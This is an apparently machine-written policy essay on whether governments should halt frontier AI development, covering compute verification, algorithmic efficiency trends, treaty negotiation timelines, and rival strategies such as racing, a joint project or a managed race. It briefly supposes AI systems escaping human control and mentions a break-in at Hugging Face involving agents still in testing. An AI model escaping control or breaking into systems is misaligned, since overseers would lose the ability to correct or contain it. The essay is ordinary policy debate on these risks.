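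Recent statements from Anthropic support the view that better methods matter a great deal. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that more efficient training lets models improve with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that McCandlish thinks outsiders had generally overestimated these figures.

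On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models and not necessarily the strongest, and that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. There still seems to be time for such an agreement. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times larger than the draft allows, and at the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about three years to complete it. But if the threefold trend continued, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 12 days by early 2031, or by mid-2029 at the sixfold rate.

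### Whether small clusters benefit as much

These dates may be too early, because small clusters may benefit less from new methods. An earlier study estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without some of the main innovations and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Including other researchers' estimates for methods they had not tested brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

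Most of the remaining gain seems to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that at 2023 scales it would need about 350 times as much. If future innovations follow this pattern, a hidden cluster will gain less from them than a frontier company will.

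However, the 2023 scale in their calculation is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, only slightly above the level at which the MIRI draft starts monitoring. Even at that scale, they estimate that efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.1 a year, which would give inspectors about six years instead of four. Their experiments used tiny models and left out reinforcement learning and anything invented after 2023, so the true rate could easily be higher.

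A halt might also change which methods researchers find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were building ever larger models. Researchers restricted to small clusters would look for methods that worked on them. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute could slow the discovery of new methods, since some show their value only at scale. If they are right, an early halt would slow that discovery as well as limit the runs, whereas methods that companies discover before a halt will remain available to anyone who wants to cheat.

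Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably do not exist yet, but that states may build them once they understand how superintelligence could affect their power. A state could bury the power lines, but the digging would take a long time and be visible to satellites. Inspectors will have the best chance of finding such sites if they start keeping records before construction begins.

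Delay could help inspectors if engineers develop chips that securely report their activity. Such chips would make declared data centres easier to check but would not reveal hidden ones. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues still believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

### How long treaties take

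Governments also need time to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed START, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991, and it took effect more than three years later. If an AI treaty took nine years to negotiate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000 at the threefold rate and 10 million at the sixfold rate. Neither trend can be relied on for that long, but the fall would be large even during shorter talks. The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks lasted two and a half years, and over that time the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 16 at the threefold rate and 88 at the sixfold rate.

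Governments that wait for a clear warning before they begin talking need that warning to come years before the danger does. Fear may make leaders move faster. In 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a partial nuclear test ban in less than two weeks. But they had been discussing a ban since 1958, and they finished quickly partly by leaving out underground tests, which had caused the worst arguments about inspections. Negotiators of an AI halt could not avoid inspections that way.

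Scher and colleagues describe six stages that governments could begin before they are ready for a halt. They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the second stage, they would confidentially tell each other about their most powerful AI systems and data centres, and give notice of major training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The halt would not take effect until the fourth. The last two stages would be to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then to build it safely.

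They expect several agreements instead of one, as there were for nuclear weapons. States agreed on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970, and START came two decades later. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would fit the second stage, but neither government is known to have promised to give notice of training runs.

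The staged path has no timetable, so it could be as slow as START, and companies could keep building stronger models throughout the first three stages. But the early steps would be useful even if the leaders never agreed to a halt, and they would shorten the negotiations if the leaders later became alarmed.

### One chance in ten

The remaining argument is that extinction cannot be undone. Scher and colleagues add an estimate that AI has about a 10% chance of causing it. They point out that governments take strict precautions against dangers such as nuclear accidents, which are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They conclude that the risk from AI is unacceptable and that governments should stop development.

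The estimate of the danger comes from people's opinions. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. Bengio said in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Amodei has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that something will go "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation.

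These figures are weak measurements, and they do not all measure the same thing. Amodei's wording could cover a terrible war or an engineered plague that most people survived. The survey answers apply only if someone builds the technology. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so there is no record to check the estimates against, and people who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting what it will do to civilisation. The figures show that many informed people take the danger seriously, but a government cannot tell from them whether the true chance is 2% or 30%.

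The argument still holds if the probability is below 10%, since even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average. But governments are choosing between a halt now and a halt later, so they also need to know how much danger a delay would add. If a 10% chance were spread evenly over 20 years, a year's delay would add half a percentage point. If nobody could build a superintelligence for a decade and a halt remained feasible, the same delay would add almost nothing. Irreversibility is a strong reason to halt at some point, but a reason to halt now only if the danger is near or the chance to prevent it is disappearing.

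### What waiting could gain

The most direct harm from a halt would be the loss of benefits from better AI. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. The delay would save lives on average only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, a reduction of less than 0.01 points would be enough. These figures leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and counting them would favour the halt. The MIRI draft would reduce the loss of benefits by letting people keep existing models and develop specialised systems for uses such as medicine.

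Waiting could also let researchers study models more like the ones they fear, and perhaps use them to help solve alignment. Scher and colleagues call reliance on such help "an irresponsible gamble", because early models may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may already be too dangerous to trust. Their objection is weaker against waiting for better tests or a better understanding of today's models, but researchers could continue much of that work during a halt.

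Rules written now might also be designed for the wrong technology. When Anthropic supported a Californian AI safety law, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. By June 2026 it was recommending 10^25. McCandlish said that relying on the higher figure alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, 凤凰网 reports. The MIRI draft lets officials revise its thresholds, but it depends on dangerous AI still needing a lot of training compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge early signs that this may be changing, since newer models also improve by doing more computation when they answer.

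Finally, a halt could come too early to be much use. If voters and companies would tolerate only a ten-year halt, governments might use up those years while models were still fairly weak and have none left when they needed them. Supporters can reply that starting too late is the worse mistake, since a halt that starts a year early wastes a year, while one that starts a month late may fail completely. This is a good answer if governments could halt again later, but a weaker one if an early halt that seemed pointless would make the public refuse another.

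### Agreements that start on a signal

A government that cannot decide when to stop could now sign an agreement that takes effect later. States would agree in advance on signs of danger, and a halt would begin when those signs appeared. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, notes that such "if-then" commitments suit people with very different expectations of AI progress. Those who expect no danger would expect the halt never to begin, and those who expect danger soon would have finished negotiating the agreement in time. Wagman's proposed pact between the United States and China would work this way.

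Some companies have made similar commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes safety frameworks in which developers name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Under a treaty, outsiders would have to judge whether a model had such a capability.

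Such agreements depend on good tests, and Open Philanthropy warns that capability evaluations "are not on track" for this role. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A sudden jump in the speed of progress might be easier to spot. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling of that speed, their method usually detected it within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed. If there were a 10% chance of a real doubling and the method always caught it, only about 23% of its alarms would be genuine.

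Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using such alarms as a reason to investigate. Under a treaty, an alarm could likewise trigger inspections and a short pause, with a full halt only if inspectors confirmed the danger. Delay would still be a problem. Detecting a doubling in the speed of progress would take three months, and the MIRI draft allows another 120 days for bringing chips under monitoring, for a total of about seven months. By then, a company progressing at twice its old speed would have made as much progress as it used to make in 14 months.

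Any dispute would add to the delay. METR thought that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold for faster research by August 2026, but the company did not announce this until November. A government that believed it was about to win the race would have much stronger reasons to dispute the evidence.

An if-then agreement would let companies continue unless there was clear evidence of danger. Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity would instead hold them back whenever the evidence about safety was unclear. This seems safer, because nobody has to recognise the danger in time, but it is closer to an immediate halt, and it would be harder to persuade people who doubt the danger to accept it.

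The parties would still have to choose what to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute, because much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much they speed up research. Both are closer to the real concern than the size of a training run, but harder to measure.

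### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues leave open the exact conditions for ending a halt. They suggest that researchers should first have years of success in solving alignment-related problems and a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

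It is unclear how researchers could meet the alignment conditions. To show that a method works on a superintelligence, they would eventually have to try it on systems more capable than any the halt allows. The agreement could let them build slightly stronger models in steps, but each step would again raise the question of whether the next model might be dangerous. Requiring consensus could also keep the halt in place forever if a few respected scientists always objected. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to loosen the limits, so either could prolong the halt to serve its own interests.

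A halt could also fail. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between letting a secret project win and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. Their draft agreement leaves existing chips in place, so a country that broke it could move quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

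Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades, and it would also have to remain verifiable throughout. If illegal research still improved training methods by 50% a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall a hundredfold in about 11 years. To make that fall take at least 20 years, governments would have to keep the improvement below about 26% a year, compared with 200% under the threefold trend. A halt of several decades would therefore depend more on stopping research into training methods, which is much harder for inspectors to see, than on finding large data centres.

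## Does urgency argue for a halt, or for something else?

A halt that lasts for decades and restricts research requires a great deal of governments, and many people who think superintelligence is close would prefer a different response. Dina (2026) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund, gave his investors a date of 2028 for superintelligence in a letter in November (*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. Scher and colleagues also think superintelligence could come soon.

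Yet Aschenbrenner is betting on Anthropic, Amodei runs it, and Scher and colleagues want all companies like it to stop. They disagree less about when superintelligence will arrive than about whether a developer could learn to control it before being overtaken by a rival. The main policy proposals depend on different answers to that question.

| Policy | Alignment | Rivals | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
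| Win the race | The leader can solve it in the time it can spare | They would not keep to a halt, and cannot sabotage the leader | Long enough to slow down before the end |
| One joint project | Researchers can solve it if nobody hurries them | The main powers join, and everyone else stops | Outsiders are too far behind to matter |
| Manage the race | Tests reveal problems in time to fix them | They keep going, but do not punish modest caution | Large enough to pay for precautions |
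| Halt | Nobody can solve it soon | They accept inspections, or others can stop them | Too short for one country to stop alone |

### Win first, then set the rules

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for winning the race in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies had to build it before China did. He expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules on safety and the spread of the technology. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said the race would decide "whether liberal democracy survives".

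Amodei proposed something similar that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and use its lead in AI to get other countries to join. Like a treaty, both plans would end in international rules, but the winning side would write them.

A lead also matters for safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. In his January essay, he describes a lead as a buffer that lets democracies build AI more carefully. He thinks they might use it well because he considers misalignment a real risk but not an inevitable one. In his experience, models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly.

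The American lead is currently small. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts it at seven months, close to MIRI's estimate. If the leader kept two of those months to be sure of winning, it could spend the other five on alignment. That would be plenty if alignment mostly required careful testing, but far too little if it required decades of work.

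Tighter chip controls could lengthen the lead enough to make the leader careful, but a lead that long might also make its rival desperate. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If Chinese leaders believed that, they would have a strong reason to sabotage American projects before the gap grew that wide.

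In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances would still matter. He also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

The politics have also gone against Aschenbrenner's plan, which depended on governments to act. Dubach judged that by May 2026, eight of Aschenbrenner's technical and infrastructure forecasts had come true and eight other forecasts had failed. The failed forecasts included a merger of the leading laboratories, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. The US government has instead loosened its chip export controls, a change that the Council on Foreign Relations thought could advance China's computing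 power by two to three years in 2026 alone.

Some supporters of racing object to any slowdown. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that even the restraint Amodei proposed in September helps China. That view is reasonable for someone who thinks the winner will stay in control of the AI. But if the winner might lose control, there is little benefit in finishing first with no time for precautions.

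### One project for the whole world

If racing is the problem, the leading countries could build superintelligence together. In 2023 Miotti and two co-authors proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to build advanced AI. Its researchers would have no competitors, so the pressure to cut corners in Armstrong and colleagues' model would disappear. China might also prefer an equal share in one project to permanent second place under a halt.

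Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that a joint project would still need a ban everywhere else, because otherwise outsiders could overtake it. Miotti and his co-authors included such a ban in their proposal. A joint project therefore needs most of the inspections and penalties that a halt needs, plus an agreement on how to share the most powerful technology ever built, so it is not an easier alternative for governments that find a halt too difficult.

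Their main objection is that cooperation would not supply the missing knowledge. An international team of alchemists, they write, cannot turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can. They also doubt that officials could keep refusing risky experiments for decades while scientists promised cures for cancer. If a committee had a 99% chance of rejecting each dangerous proposal, and its decisions were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of rejecting all of 100 such proposals.

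They find the same pressure in the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, when NASA launched a space shuttle after three delays, and at Chernobyl, where operators went ahead with a test after repeated delays. They conclude that three delays seem to be "the human limit". Two disasters cannot establish that, and NASA had postponed the previous shuttle flight at least six times, yet its crew came home safely. But officials do face pressure to say yes, and MIRI's council would face it too whenever someone asked it to loosen a limit.

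Supporters of a halt and supporters of a joint project disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, though they would first try to make adult humans more intelligent. Scher and colleagues might end their halt with a single monitored project, but only after researchers had a record of success in alignment. Supporters of a joint project expect the project itself to produce that success. Starting later is safer unless alignment research needs models stronger than the halt allows, and nobody knows whether it does.

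### Keep racing, with brakes

Governments could also let the race continue and try to make it less dangerous. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, summarises a strategy from the American research organisation RAND. Because nobody knows how the next phase will go, RAND wants the United States to preserve its "Freedom of Action" by investing in AI safety, tracking computing power at home and abroad, developing technology to verify possible agreements and preparing emergency plans. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, treats risk management as a core part of competing, so a country would not have to choose between the two.

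Amodei proposes rules like those for aircraft in his policy essay. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release. He accepts that stronger measures may be necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

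Rules like these probably wouldn't cost enough to lose the race, judging by Astral Codex Ten's estimate for somewhat lighter ones. They would protect people if dangerous behaviour showed up in tests and if early failures were small enough to learn from. But July's break-in at Hugging Face showed that the rules would also have to cover how companies use models internally.

RAND's plan also has a deadline, though its name doesn't suggest one, because a government that merely waits may lose the option of a halt it can verify. Keeping track of chips and developing inspection technology now would preserve that option. A managed race that includes this work is a sensible hedge for a government unsure about alignment, but one that consists only of release tests relies on alignment turning out to be manageable.

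### When a halt is the better answer

The case for a halt is strongest for someone who thinks alignment will take much longer than any lead over rivals would last, but it doesn't require certainty about that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, and say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They propose preparing for a halt of decades because governments could shorten a long halt more easily than extend a short one. They add that someone optimistic about alignment might still want the time to deal with unemployment, misuse or concentrated power.

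Amodei's main objection to a halt has been that it is impossible. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop without a way to enforce an agreement. In the same essay he criticised people who treat a vague argument about an AI's incentives as proof that it will seek power. His own prediction about China was also an argument from incentives, and nobody had tested it by offering China a halt that both sides could verify.

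Amodei has since softened his position. On 6 December 2026 he wrote that the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that the pause would have to be verifiable. Amodei also doubts that a halt would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists the measures he prefers: national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers.

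Seeking an agreement with China to halt is reasonable even if it is unlikely to succeed. The United States would lose very little from a Chinese refusal if it promised to stop only once inspectors could confirm that China had stopped too. But Amodei also wants to deny China chips, which adds to Beijing's suspicion of American motives. An offer to relax the chip controls once inspectors were in place would be more convincing.

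A near date for superintelligence argues for a halt only when combined with doubts about alignment. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 has good reason to race for a lead if they think five careful months would be enough to control it, but not if they think the problem will take 20 years, because no realistic lead would be long enough.

### Electricity, asteroids and AI

Other critics reject the urgency. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. New methods can appear quickly, but companies must then build products, and people and institutions must change how they work. After Edison opened his first central power station, nearly 40 years passed before electricity showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign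 their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades.

The limits are strictest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will give AI important powers only after it has proved itself in less important work. They therefore expect that a system that misinterpreted its instructions would fail long before it could threaten humanity. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem.

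They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 before further measurements ruled out a collision. The comparison is useful but limited, because the astronomers knew when the asteroid would arrive and did not bring it closer by studying it, while AI companies learn about dangerous capabilities partly by building stronger models.

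Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens largely accepts this argument about jobs but denies that jobs are the main question. Slow adoption is less relevant to an AI that escapes, because it does not have to wait for institutions such as hospitals to reorganize. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow adoption process.

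The Hugging Face incident fits poorly with their view that risks come mainly from deploying AI, since the agents were still in testing. But Hugging Face's use of an open model to defend itself supports their recommended policy of resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm.

For Narayanan and Kapoor, resilience means helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and giving defenders good AI tools. They think restrictions on AI would help for only a few months before others caught up. MIRI uses nearly the same figure to argue that a halt must include everyone. Scher and colleagues reply that some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against, and that attackers may gain new abilities before defenders have repaired their systems. Narayanan and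 Kapoor concede that the change in cybersecurity will not be smooth by default.

Some measures make sense on either view. Narayanan and Kapoor support early-warning systems, mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These would also help governments prepare for a halt. The two views conflict over open models, which strengthen defenders if AI is a normal technology but could make an uncontrollable system impossible to recall if it isn't.

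### The plateau that did not last

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) rejected the urgency on different grounds. It argued that progress had plateaued, that adding data and computing power seemed to have "hit a wall", and that the leading language models were becoming interchangeable. It said future gains would come from useful applications.

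Events have gone against the idea of a plateau, as OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts and METR's assessment of Anthropic show. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was speeding up despite Amodei's appeals for a slowdown. Brookings had a point about computing power, since Anthropic now says that better methods have contributed more than larger training runs. But a slowdown in one source of progress did not mean that progress as a whole had stopped. A plateau is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss superintelligence, though none of this shows that it is imminent.

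### How alarm can feed the race

The Brookings article also shows that officials who believe superintelligence is near may treat it as a reason to stay ahead of China. It cites the historian Chris Miller, who traces the American chip controls of 2022 to a conclusion within the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. According to the article, talk of superintelligence then led to tighter controls in 2023 and January 2025. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued in 2026 that if superintelligence was achievable, controls should go "to the limits of enforceability".

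O'Shaughnessy (2023), in the Carnegie Endowment commentary *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, warned that belief in an imminent superintelligence could push decisions on chips towards extreme measures. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) adds that technology companies use the contest with China to fend off regulation. Campaigners for a halt therefore take a risk when they stress how soon superintelligence will come and how powerful it will be, because a politician who remembers only those two points has a reason to race. The argument for stopping depends on a further claim, that nobody could control it.

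### Present harms and missed dates

O'Shaughnessy also feared that a focus on superintelligence would take attention from existing problems. He pointed to promises the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023, which covered only future models stronger than any then available. The companies promised little about the unreliability or economic effects of products they were already selling. He added that treating AI as a security emergency moves decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups and poorer countries are not represented.

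O'Shaughnessy's evidence was a few examples, but others have tested part of his argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about what the public says after reading a headline, but it does not settle his complaint, which was mostly about how officials use their limited time and political capital.

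Urgent warnings can also lose their force. Amodei thinks some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and that this made a backlash inevitable. He wrote that by 2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, although the danger was closer. Lobbying and the money to be made from AI probably contributed too.

The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even if that forecast is sound, there is about an even chance that 2028 will begin without such an AI, and critics will then call the forecast a false alarm. Campaigners would be safer relying on the argument that a halt is getting harder to verify, because that argument does not depend on predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

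### Emergency powers

The most serious objection to urgency is that it could justify powers that governments never give back. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a government measure extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who would not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. MIRI's proposed halt would do the first two. It would not have to bypass lawmaking, since legislatures could debate and ratify a treaty, but a president could bypass them by declaring an emergency.

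They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so enforcement would need ever more control over models and researchers. At present, frontier AI depends more on scarce chips than they suggest, but their objection will become stronger if better methods keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous model needs.

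Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They propose to limit abuse of the treaty by defining the authorities' powers narrowly, making their work transparent and putting several countries in charge.

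This answer is persuasive if an obedient superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If superintelligence is distant, governments would accept real surveillance to avoid a dictatorship that might never come. The treaty would also give the Chinese government, which already watches its citizens closely, an official reason to track scientists. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States also conducts extensive surveillance, but that precedent is hardly reassuring.

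Narayanan and Kapoor ask anyone who wants extraordinary measures to say in advance where those measures would stop. The MIRI draft partly does this by exempting small clusters and most research. But its drafters expect that they might have to lower the chip limit and widen the research ban to cover new approaches to AI. A parliament that ratified the treaty could insist on a new vote before each extension, but the delay would give anyone who found a better training method a few months' head start on the inspectors.
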